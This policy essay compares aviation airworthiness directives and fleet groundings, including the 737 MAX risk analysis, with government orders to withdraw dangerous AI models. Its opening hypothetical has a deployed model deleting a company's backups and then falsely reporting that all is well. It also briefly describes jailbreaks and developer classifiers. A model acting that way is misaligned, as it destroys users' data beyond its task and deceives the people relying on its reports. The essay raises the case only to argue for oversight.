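# Aircraft groundings and airworthiness directives as a template for AI emergencies

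## Two ways to respond to a dangerous technology

Once aviation regulators find an aircraft design unsafe, they can order the owners of every aircraft of that design to inspect it, change it or stop flying it, without having to show that anyone meant harm. Whether governments need a similar power over AI models became a practical question in 2026. In a hypothetical test case, a developer or outside tester discovers that a model widely used at work and at home behaves dangerously in some ordinary situations. For example, when a user tells it to free up disk space, it deletes a company's backups and then reports that everything is in order. Nobody has hacked or tricked it. Thousands of copies are running, and someone has to decide within hours whether they stay in service.

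The United States has no settled procedure for that decision. Third Way, a Washington think tank, calls US governance of model releases opaque and ad hoc. AI companies submit their models voluntarily to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a budget of $15 million. In June 2026, the government used export control law to act against two models from the AI developer Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI regulation should follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and that government should have the release of an unsafe model "blocked or reversed". The essay discusses testing models before release at length but says little about how to reverse a release.

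### Hazards and adversaries

In a hazard-centric response, people organise their work around removing a dangerous condition, whoever or whatever caused it. The Cirrus Vision Jet, a small private jet, is an example. In three incidents, an automatic protection system engaged when it should not have, and the nose pitched down without a command from the pilot. The FAA had no culprit to pursue and did not need one to act. It grounded the entire fleet of some seventy aircraft, as FLYING Magazine reported in *FAA Grounds All Cirrus Vision Jets over Angle of Attack Issues*, until mechanics had carried out specified maintenance, including replacing the indicators that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

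In an adversary-centric response, people focus on identifying, stopping and deterring a hostile actor. Suppose a company notices that a stranger has been logging in to its network with a stolen password. Its security staff try to work out who the intruder is and what the intruder has reached, block further access, and keep evidence for the police. Because the intruder may react to anything they do, the staff may hide for a while that they have noticed the intrusion.

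Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) draw a similar distinction, based on intent, in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*: safety deals with unintended failures, and security with deliberate attacks. Their example of a message sent over a noisy line shows how a defence that works against accidents may fail against an attacker. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. This catches random corruption, but not an eavesdropper who rewrites the message and computes a new checksum to match. To guard against that, the sender needs a secret key.

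The opposite mismatch can also happen. In the case of the deleted backups, a team that starts by looking for an intruder will find nobody, and the copies will keep deleting backups during the search.

Real cases often involve both safety and security. Lin and colleagues point out that an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can cause a crash, which turns a security breach into a safety failure, and that an innocent flaw in a model gives attackers something to exploit. A patch for the flaw may then create a new vulnerability. For AI, the most important mixed case is the jailbreak, a way of phrasing or structuring requests that gets a model past its protections. A malicious jailbreak is a security matter if incidents are sorted by intent, but the vulnerability is in the product and remains available to the next person who finds it. A regulator could order the developer to fix it without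 knowing who used it first, while investigators pursue that person separately. The cause of an incident therefore doesn't determine which response it needs, and sometimes it needs both.

### Directives and groundings

Regulators ordinarily respond to a hazard in an aircraft by issuing an airworthiness directive (AD). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* defines ADs as legally enforceable rules to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. The FAA issues one when it finds that one of these products has an unsafe condition and that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design, meaning the approved design that all aircraft of a model share.

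Most airworthiness directives (ADs) are undramatic. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification by the Numbers* put the total in 2022 at more than 300 a year. A recent one, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2026), was published on November 27, 2026. Some operators of Airbus A320s had reported that engines stalled in icing weather, either during take-off or as the crew increased thrust for it on the ground. The directive covers the BD-500, a different airliner with a different engine of similar design. The Canadian regulator decided that it could not exclude the same fault in the BD-500, with a possible shutdown of both engines at a critical moment, and the FAA followed. The aircraft can still fly, but the flight manual now forbids take-off in freezing fog when visibility is below 150 metres. The regulators acted because the engine designs were similar, even though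 all the stalls the FAA described had happened on another aircraft with another engine.

A grounding is an order that no aircraft of a type may fly until its owners meet stated conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in *What are Airworthiness Directives?* that groundings are extremely rare, but may be the only option when no corrective measure can be ready in a short time. Otherwise, the regulator gives owners a deadline, which is shorter when the danger is more serious. When owners must act in less than 30 days, EASA normally issues an emergency airworthiness directive, without prior public comment. Most emergency directives still let the aircraft keep flying.

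The FAA grounded an aircraft type as recently as October 2026, after an Elixir, a French two-seat trainer, crashed fatally on a production test flight in France earlier that month. *FAA Grounds Elixir Trainers* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA issued an airworthiness directive on October 13 without inviting comment beforehand. The directive took effect the next day and barred all US Elixirs, an estimated three aircraft, from flight. French and European authorities were still investigating the accident, and the ban was an interim measure until the FAA approved inspection or modification procedures.

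A model grounding, by extension, is a binding order to withdraw or restrict a deployed AI model because of a hazard in the model or its safeguards. How developers deploy models determines what such an order would have to cover.

### How a developer deploys a model

The AI models at issue here consist of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer trains one set and then runs many identical copies at once on many machines, so two users on different continents are in effect using the same product. Usually neither user holds the weights. They send requests over the internet to servers the developer runs, or they buy access through a cloud company. Microsoft (2026), for instance, offers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to its cloud customers and lists it as "Hosted on Anthropic". In other arrangements, the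 cloud company holds a copy of the weights in its own data centres, so a developer that wants to withdraw the model needs either that company's cooperation or technical control over the copy.

A model's safeguards are refusal training, which changes the weights themselves, and filters, monitoring and access rules, which are separate from the weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also required that records of all traffic be kept for 30 days so that its staff could detect attacks spread over many requests.

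A developer can release the same weights as more than one product. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. It kept this arrangement for their successors in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. This matters for any order to withdraw a model, because a danger in the weights is probably present in both products. If a classifier has failed, the developer may be able to repair or tighten it without changing the weights, much as the freezing-fog AD changed a manual and not the engine.

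Open-weight models are different because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, without the original developer's filters and monitoring. Users can also train the refusals out of their copies. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall existing copies, and it may not know who has them.

### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

The comparison with aviation is attractive partly because every copy of a deployed model shares one design, so a defect in the weights of one copy is a defect in all of them. It is also attractive because one party can often stop every copy. In aviation, every owner and operator of an affected aircraft must comply with the airworthiness directive, and the FAA treats anyone who operates a product without complying as violating its rules. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend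 access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable two models for all its customers after a government order.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker in two other ways. First, a regulator has no certified design against which to compare a model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that engineers must show that safety-critical aircraft software, such as flight control, will fail no more than once in a billion working hours, and it finds no comparable threshold in AI regulation. Evaluators do not agree on what to measure, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that the capabilities themselves change quickly. Second, a model acts, and people can misuse it. It writes and runs code, chooses its own intermediate steps, and will help a burglar as readily as a locksmith if its safeguards cannot tell them apart. Amodei acknowledges that a time may come, perhaps relatively soon, when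 the most powerful systems resemble weapons-usable nuclear materials more than airplanes.

AI governance could still borrow from aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models while they are running, finds aviation most informative on incident reporting, and it accepts that older regimes offer partial lessons for AI rather than a complete template. The sensible course is to check each part of the aviation system separately.

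### What a template must supply

A template for AI emergencies has to supply five things, and each can serve as a test of any proposal.

1. A trigger. Officials need to know what finding justifies an order, and it has to be one that they can make in hours, on incomplete evidence. The FAA's trigger joins an unsafe condition to its likely presence in other products of the same design. For a hosted model the second half is nearly automatic, because the copies are identical. The first half is where the missing certified design hurts.

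2. An authority. Some named body must have the legal power to give the order, and the technical competence to judge the evidence. Third Way's complaint about voluntary review applies here: a company that may walk away from a review is under nobody's authority.

3. An executable order. The order must tell particular people to do something that they are able to do. "Disable this model on your servers" passes when the developer or a known cloud partner controls every copy. Addressed to everyone who has ever downloaded a set of open weights, the same words would be close to empty.

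4. A way back into service. Return to service is the regulator's decision that people may use a grounded product again, with whatever conditions it attaches. Owners of the Vision Jet knew what maintenance would end their grounding. Owners of the Elixir had to wait for someone to devise a procedure and for the FAA to approve it, which is a weaker position but still a defined one. Without either, an emergency order can turn into a permanent ban that nobody ever decided on.

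5. A check on abuse. A government that can switch off a product within hours can do it to punish a company, or to favour that company's rivals. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers speech which the constitution protects. Amodei, who wants the government to have more power over releases, asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions too, and would confine the power to four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

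## How an aviation authority orders a fix or a grounding

Under 14 CFR Part 39, *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues an AD when a product has an unsafe condition and that condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design.

### What the FAA has to find

Both findings concern the product, so they don't depend on whether anyone was malicious or careless. An AD is a rule about a class of machines rather than a punishment, and the owners and operators who must obey it have usually done nothing wrong. If a manufacturer or an airline has broken the law, the FAA can pursue it separately, and the repair need not wait for that case to finish.

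The FAA also doesn't need to wait for an accident. The second finding is about what may happen to aircraft that are still flying without trouble. An operator once saw smoke coming from behind a cabin panel of a Cirrus Vision Jet on the ground. The FAA issued an emergency AD requiring owners of certain Vision Jets to disconnect and remove the circuit cards behind the headset sockets.

The second finding also limits the power to issue an AD. A draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* says that staff must deal with a defect by other means if only one aircraft has it and others are unlikely to develop it. The draft also tells staff not to drop an AD on the manufacturer's promise that every aircraft has already been repaired. The unsafe design would still be approved, and nobody could be sure that the repair would stay in place.

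Part 39 doesn't define "unsafe condition" or set a number for how likely the harm must be. The FAA handles all the approvals for an AD internally, starting with a safety review of the suspected problem by a Corrective Action Review Board. If the board finds an unsafe condition that needs an AD, the responsible division starts one. An engineer sets out the facts on a worksheet, and the division's director or deputy director eventually signs the AD. A 2025 internal order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives*, requires the agency's lawyers to approve the AD's form and legality. For a grounding, staff must also alert the head of the Aircraft Certification Service and wait for approval before they release anything.

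### Where the evidence comes from

Manufacturers may not want to report defects in their own products, so the law requires them to. The rule, 14 CFR 21.3 (reproduced in ARSA, 2023), applies to makers of approved parts and to holders of a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of a product's design. They must report any failure, malfunction or defect in their products that they determine has led to a listed occurrence, such as a fire or an engine failure, and any defect that could lead to one.

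The 24-hour reporting deadline starts only once the company has determined that a reportable failure has occurred, according to a later paragraph that ARSA (2023) also reproduces. A company that investigates slowly, or is reluctant to reach a conclusion, could take weeks without being late. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also excuses the company from reporting failures that the company itself determines resulted from improper maintenance or use.

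Reports from airlines make up for some of this. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gives an airline 96 hours to report each day's difficulties, including the aircraft, the flight and the stage at which the trouble occurred. Airlines also name the part involved and the apparent cause, for which the regulations list wear, cracks, human error and "design deficiency" among their examples. Because the manufacturer does not screen these reports, the FAA may notice a pattern that the manufacturer has not yet decided to report.

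Accident investigators are another source, but the FAA does not have to wait for them to finish. In November 2025, an engine broke away from an MD-11 jet during take-off, along with the pylon that held it to the wing. The FAA barred all MD-11s from further flight in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), while acknowledging that the cause was still under investigation. It could act before investigators had explained why the engine came off because it only had to find that other MD-11s were likely to have or develop the same condition.

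Regulators also use ADs to gather evidence. The FAA sometimes requires owners to report what their inspections found, and then decides whether to issue another AD. EASA uses its directives to invite reports of similar failures on products that the directives do not cover.

The FAA usually needs the manufacturer's data to write an AD, which gives the manufacturer some influence. Under the draft manual, staff may ask a company for technical facts, but they may not show it a draft of the AD. Once the engineer's worksheet is approved, staff must also put a record of any substantive conversation in the public file.

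### Three speeds

An AD is a federal regulation, so the FAA must issue it under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make rules. The Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. An agency can skip these steps if it has "good cause", and two of the three procedures for issuing an AD depend on that exception.

| Procedure | When the FAA may use it | When the public comments | When it binds |
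|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, then final rule | The default for an unsafe condition | Before adoption | On the effective date in the published final rule |
| Immediately adopted rule | Owners must act too soon for prior comment, but the FAA can wait for publication | After adoption | On the effective date in the published rule |
| Emergency AD | Owners must act before the FAA could publish a rule | After the FAA publishes it | On receipt; for everyone else, on the effective date of the published version |

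The ordinary procedure also covers serious faults. A Dassault Falcon 2000EX lost both of its main generator-fed electrical circuits at once while approaching to land. In response, *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2026) required a revision of the flight manual. The FAA adopted this directive as an ordinary final rule.

For an urgent AD, good cause means that prior notice would be impracticable because the danger would continue while the public commented. The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* sets the threshold at 60 days. If owners must complete the fix sooner, there is no time for comments first. In the draft manual, the FAA bars its staff from artificially shortening a deadline to qualify for the exception, or from using a heavy workload or earlier agency delay as an excuse. The deadline must also match the claimed urgency, so giving owners a year to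 act would undermine the agency's case for an emergency.

An emergency AD binds only the people who actually receive it, according to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*. Under the draft manual, an owner who has only heard about the AD does not have to comply. The FAA's distribution office has 24 hours from receiving the signed AD to send it out, by email to airlines and by post to the owners in the aircraft registry.

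To bind everyone else, the FAA publishes the same requirements in the Federal Register, the government's official daily record, normally within 30 days. The two versions must match so that all owners are under the same order for the same danger. Publication took six days in the MD-11 case and 38 days in the Airbus case described below.

The FAA can write to the owners of a faulty aircraft model because it has a register of aircraft owners. The register doesn't list the appliances in each aircraft, which are separately made equipment that owners install. When an appliance is faulty, the FAA may therefore have to write to a large part of the fleet to reach the few owners who have it.

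### One directive, field by field

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched nose-down without a command from the crew. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost a little altitude, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. EASA attributes the problem to a susceptibility that a software update had introduced into one of the onboard computers. On November 28, EASA and the FAA both issued emergency ADs. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) is three pages long. The FAA adopted its requirements by reference, with a few exceptions, in a directive later published as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

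An AD's applicability field identifies the aircraft it covers. EASA listed models of the A319, A320 and A321, "all serial numbers", and divided the aircraft into two groups. Group 1 had the affected version of the elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll, in one of the configurations that Airbus had identified. Group 2 was every other aircraft on the list. The FAA counted 2,007 US aircraft, about 550 of them in Group 1. Group 2 owners only had to avoid turning their aircraft into Group 1 aircraft, so the wide coverage cost most owners nothing and stopped the fault from spreading. Under Part 39, an AD applies even if the owner has modified the aircraft. If the modification prevents the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another solution.

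The unsafe condition field states the danger, which here was an uncommanded movement of the elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down. In the worst case, this movement could put more stress on the aircraft than its structure could bear, which is much worse than what happened on the JetBlue flight. The regulators acted because of how bad the outcome could be, although Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified the computer only as a "possible contributing factor".

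The AD required replacing or modifying the affected computer, version L104, so that the aircraft had version L103+, following instructions from Airbus. Regulators often use the manufacturer's instructions because the manufacturer knows how to do the work. If those instructions conflict with the AD, owners must follow the AD.

Airlines had to comply "before next flight" after the directive took effect, which for EASA's version was at 23:59 UTC on November 29. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, or $255, and had no figure for parts. The trade publication ch-aviation, in *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), reported that the order affected about 6,000 aircraft. On newer ones, the fix was essentially to reverse a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware. The order did not ground the type, as ch-aviation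 pointed out, and airlines kept flying A320s that had a sound computer.

Under section 39.19, anyone may also propose an alternative method of compliance, which is a different fix or deadline that provides an acceptable level of safety. They may use it only after the responsible FAA manager approves it. This lets the FAA write one short rule for thousands of aircraft and handle unusual ones individually. It also lets owners use a better repair without waiting for a new AD.

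A grounded aircraft may be far from a repair base, so section 39.23 lets the FAA permit a flight to one. The FAA can attach conditions or refuse. For the A320, regulators allowed up to three such flights, without passengers and without the special long-range operations that take twin-engine aircraft far from a diversion airport. The FAA was stricter with the MD-11 and ruled out repair flights unless it specifically approved them as an alternative method of compliance.

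The last distinction is between interim and final action. An interim action controls a danger until a permanent remedy is available. Mechanics might inspect a part for cracks every few weeks until a stronger part has been developed. If both steps are known at the start, the FAA must justify acting urgently for each one separately. It generally may not use the emergency to impose a long-term modification without public comment if the modification could wait for comment. FAA staff call this "bootstrapping". The FAA may instead offer the modification as an option in the urgent AD and propose making it compulsory later.

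The MD-11 directive was interim in a more basic sense, because it required an inspection "using a method approved by" an FAA manager without describing the inspection. Six days later, the FAA replaced it with a directive of the same title, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), which added the DC-10 and MD-10 because their engine mounts were similar. That raised the number of affected US aircraft from 109 to 167.

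EASA revised its A320 directive more slowly, after a two-week public consultation in April. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued on July 8, kept the original requirement, clarified which computers were unsafe, accepted other replacements and added a change to the flight manual. In Europe, people outside the agencies therefore commented more than four months after the order had taken effect. That delay seems reasonable in an emergency, as long as the consultation does follow.

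An AD remains in force after everyone has complied. The FAA tells staff in the draft manual not to remove an AD for that reason, because the change in type design is still necessary. Removing an AD requires another rule, normally with public comment.

### Other legal routes to a grounding

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes, through an "Emergency Order of Prohibition", *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). The order was not an AD, though people often describe it as one. The FAA issued it under two sections of the aviation statute, 49 U.S.C. 40113(a) and 46105(c), rather than under Part 39.

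Section 46105(c) of the U.S. Code, in *Regulations and orders*, lets the FAA administrator issue orders at once when, in the administrator's opinion, an emergency "related to safety in air commerce" requires immediate action. The administrator may do so "with or without notice" and without following the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking procedure, but must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

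The 2019 order rested on a weaker finding than an AD does. New information from the wreckage of the second crash and refined satellite tracking data had shown some similarities with the first crash. The acting administrator found that these similarities warranted further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause". This finding did not establish that the design had an unsafe condition, let alone what the condition was.

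The order also covered more aircraft than an AD would have. Only operators of US-registered aircraft have to comply with an AD, but the order applied to every 737 MAX in US territory, including foreign ones, and to those that US airlines flew elsewhere. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The order did not prescribe a repair and would remain in force until the FAA rescinded or modified it. In the meantime, the FAA could allow flights without passengers for storage, maintenance and testing.

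The FAA eventually issued an AD as part of returning the aircraft to service. Its *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) lifted the order in stages from November 18, 2020. According to the FAA (2020), publication of the AD, which required corrective action before further flight, made the order unnecessary for the existing US fleet. Airlines also had to train pilots and carry out maintenance. The order kept the aircraft on the ground while investigators and engineers worked out what was wrong, and the AD then specified what owners had to do about it.

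Emergency orders and airworthiness directives (ADs) overlap, since the MD-11 directive also grounded a fleet before anyone knew the cause. An emergency order is more useful when the FAA is not ready to make a finding about the design, or when it needs to stop foreign aircraft too. The advantage of an AD is that it normally includes a way for aircraft to return to flight.

The third route is to suspend the type certificate, as the FAA did with the DC-10 in 1979. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA can amend, suspend or revoke type certificates. Suspension grounds the fleet indirectly, because each aircraft's own airworthiness certificate depends on its conforming to an approved design, and the design's approval is no longer in force.

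This route comes closest of the three to an accusation. The U.S. Code (2020) requires the FAA to tell the certificate holder the "charges or other reasons" for its action and, except in an emergency, to give the holder a chance to answer. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that also investigates accidents. In an emergency, the holder has ten days to appeal and must surrender the certificate in the meantime, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. The words "or other reasons" allow for a suspension without blame, but the procedure is a dispute between the FAA and one company and is not designed to tell thousands of owners how to repair their aircraft.

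### Penalties and court review

Anyone who operates an aircraft without meeting an airworthiness directive breaks the law on every flight. The 737 MAX order worked the same way, with civil penalties per flight of up to $13,333 for an individual or small business and up to $1,466 for a pilot or other crew member, at 2019 rates. The FAA could also suspend or revoke an airline's operating certificate, which would deter an airline even though fines of that size would not. It can also ask a federal court to enforce an order.

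Owners and manufacturers can also challenge an order in court. *Judicial review*, section 46110 of the U.S. Code's aviation statute, gives anyone with a substantial interest in an FAA order 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. The court can affirm, change or set aside the order, and can order the FAA to conduct further proceedings. It must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. It normally considers only objections the petitioner already raised with the agency, unless there was a reasonable ground for not raising them. Someone who received an emergency order without warning would presumably have such a ground.

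A petition does not suspend the order by itself. The petitioner must persuade the court that there is good cause for a stay, and the court must give the FAA reasonable notice before granting one. A short grounding may end before the 60 days run out, so a stay is probably the only court remedy that could get aircraft flying sooner. Judges considering a stay have to weigh the airline's losses against a possible crash, based on technical findings that they are legally required to respect. The system clearly favours enforcing the order before hearing objections to it. This is workable partly because the FAA has to give written reasons, which the court can examine.

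### Europe and the country of design

EASA follows a similar procedure under EU law. Its power to issue ADs comes from Part 21.A.3B of Regulation 748/2012, and a separate regulation forbids anyone to operate an affected aircraft without complying with the AD. For less urgent matters, EASA first publishes a proposed AD for comment. The final version normally takes effect 14 days after issue, according to EASA's A320 proposal (EASA, 2026). Even in an emergency, EASA sets one effective date and time for everyone. Owners in Europe therefore all faced the same deadline for the A320, while the FAA's order took effect for each US owner on receipt.

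Aircraft of one design are registered in many countries, so the authority of the country of design (the FAA for Boeing, EASA for Airbus) normally takes the lead. A manufacturer reports failures to its own authority, and the FAA long ago accepted that it would receive reports about foreign products from the foreign authority instead of directly from the manufacturer. Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, requires countries to exchange safety information about aircraft in service, and bilateral agreements add further duties. When the lead authority finds an unsafe condition, it notifies the others, and each decides what to require of the aircraft on its own register.

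One authority can follow another very quickly. The FAA issued its A320 directive on the same day as EASA. Without repeating the engineering work, it made its own finding that the condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It also changed a few details and left out one model it had never certified.

The FAA also notifies foreign authorities of its significant safety actions. On March 20, 2019, it sent them a notice explaining why it had grounded the 737 MAX and saying that the order was still in force (FAA, 2019). Many of them had grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Annex 8 makes the country of design responsible for issuing mandatory safety information about its products, but other authorities can still act first.

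The FAA has the same freedom with foreign designs. According to the draft manual, the FAA should warn the lead authority early, share its data and discuss the proposed fix. If the lead authority still does not act, the FAA can issue its own AD, but it must explain why in the text. This requirement seems a good compromise, since it discourages needless disagreement without giving the manufacturer's home country a veto.

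Lifting a grounding can cause a similar problem, because one country may clear an aircraft on easier terms than another. When the FAA rescinded its 737 MAX order, it still had to consider foreign 737 MAX aircraft flying into the United States. It said it would rely on Annex 8 and Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, under which countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet the international minimum. If a foreign authority did not require the corrected design or something at least as safe, the FAA would restrict that country's 737 MAX aircraft from flying in US airspace.

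## When the risk is high enough to ground an aircraft type

Before grounding an aircraft, officials have to judge how many people might die if it keeps flying while someone prepares a fix. After a Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's short-haul airliner, crashed in October 2018, the FAA made that judgement and let the type keep flying. A second MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346, and the FAA then grounded the type for 20 months.

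### The first crash and the pilots' instructions

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent a flight control computer a far too high value for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In response, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

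Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing's safety review board reviewed the details in November 2018, in slides that the U.S. House of Representatives later published. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. Pilots could override it with a switch on the control column. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

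The FAA issued an emergency AD on November 7. It warned that a faulty sensor could make the stabiliser pitch the nose down and required airlines to remind pilots how to recover (FlightGlobal, 2019), but it did not mention MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee after an 18-month investigation, found that the FAA had named MCAS in a draft of the AD and then deleted the name. Most MAX pilots first learned that the system existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines on November 10, after the airlines had pressed the company for more information.

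The AD made pilots the main protection against the fault. At a meeting on November 27, officials of the American Airlines pilots' union challenged Boeing about MCAS's dependence on a single sensor. A Boeing official answered that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". He expected a software fix in "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, later defended keeping the aircraft flying by arguing, as Boeing had, that the design relied on pilots to intervene.

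Boeing had evidence that pilots might not intervene in time. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing noted the episode in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA or the airlines.

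### How the FAA estimates the risk

The FAA estimated the remaining danger using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes TARAM as a process for calculating the risk from safety problems in airliners already in service. FAA staff use the results to decide whether a condition is unsafe and what to do about it.

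In outline, an engineer estimates how often a fault will occur, how likely it is to cause a crash, and how many people a crash would kill, and multiplies these figures by the amount of flying. The engineer does this for the fleet's whole remaining life, assuming the fault is never fixed, to see whether the FAA needs to act. To see whether the aircraft can fly until a fix is ready, the engineer repeats the calculation for only those months.

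A lifetime fleet risk above 0.02, or one expected fatal accident for every fifty such problems, requires at least an airworthiness directive, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. For the MAX, the FAA estimated 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths.

FAA staff completed this analysis on December 3, 2018. They assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that, with the instructions in the November AD, only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every hundred on board.

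Accounts differ on how many years the estimate covered. The House committee gives 30, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. Both may be right if Boeing delivered the aircraft over 15 years and each flew for 30, since the last one would then retire after 45.

### The arithmetic of waiting

The lifetime estimate is easier to interpret as a rate. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years:

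15.4 ÷ 144,000 ≈ 0.000107 fatal accidents per aircraft-year

That is one fatal accident for about every 9,350 years of flying by a single aircraft. If each aircraft flew for 45 years instead, it would be one for about every 14,000 years.

Far fewer aircraft were flying while Boeing prepared the fix. The worldwide fleet had reached 387 by March 2019, and the FAA expected the fix by July, about eight months after the analysis. Treating the fleet as 387 aircraft for the whole period gives 258 aircraft-years:

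387 × 8/12 × 0.000107 ≈ 0.028 fatal accidents

This is about one chance in 36 of a fatal crash before the fix, or one in 54 at the lower rate. Boeing's worksheet used 560 aircraft, the fleet size it expected to reach before the fix. Even with that many aircraft for the full eight months, the chance would be only about one in 25.

An estimate of 15 crashes is therefore compatible with a small interim risk. The estimate covered decades and assumed that nobody would fix MCAS while the fleet grew to thousands of aircraft, whereas the FAA expected new software within about eight months. In its review board form from December, the FAA wrote that it did not ground the type because "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines could install the change. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM analysis supported this conclusion.

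Still, the FAA was accepting a much higher risk than it would in a new design. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the estimated rate is roughly 36 times the usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Regulators do accept higher risks for short periods, because otherwise almost any serious defect would ground a fleet. But that makes the interim estimate very important, and this one depended heavily on the guess about pilots. The table changes only that guess.

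| Crews who fail to recover | Expected fatal accidents in eight months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.028 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.4 | 75% |

The last row matches what had happened by December 2018. MCAS had misfired on two flights of the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive days, and only the first crew recovered. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, pointed this out to the FAA's administrator at a hearing in December 2019. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, but they did not support assuming that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

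The other half of the estimate, how often MCAS would misfire, seems to have been reasonable. If one misfire in a hundred leads to a crash, then a crash rate of 0.000107 per aircraft-year implies about one misfire every 94 aircraft-years. Between December 3 and the second crash on March 10, the fleet flew for about 90 aircraft-years and had one misfire, which is close to the expected number. A single event can't confirm a rate, but it suggests that the FAA's main mistake was in estimating how often pilots would fail to recover from a misfire.

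The guess may have been based on little data. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for a different TARAM analysis he had asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable figure. He said TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

The National Academies' panel recommended that the FAA measure how crews actually perform, set out how to account for uncertain inputs, and have outsiders review the analysis after significant incidents. It also found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in TARAM. The panel could not examine the MAX analysis because FAA management refused to discuss it.

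The FAA could have tested its assumption more directly by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator and making MCAS misfire without warning. The test would have taken days or weeks, and its result mattered more than any other number in the calculation.

The expected date of the fix was also unreliable. Boeing first estimated six weeks, then July 2019, and the FAA did not approve the aircraft's return until November 2020. Part of that delay came from the closer scrutiny after the second crash, so the fix might have arrived sooner if the fleet had kept flying. Still, the risk grows with every month a fix is late, and regulators usually have to rely on the manufacturer's estimate of when it will be ready.

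### Three days in March

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed all 157 people on board. China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA instead notified other countries that the plane could continue to fly. It acknowledged that people were comparing the crash to Lion Air's, but it had no data to draw conclusions from.

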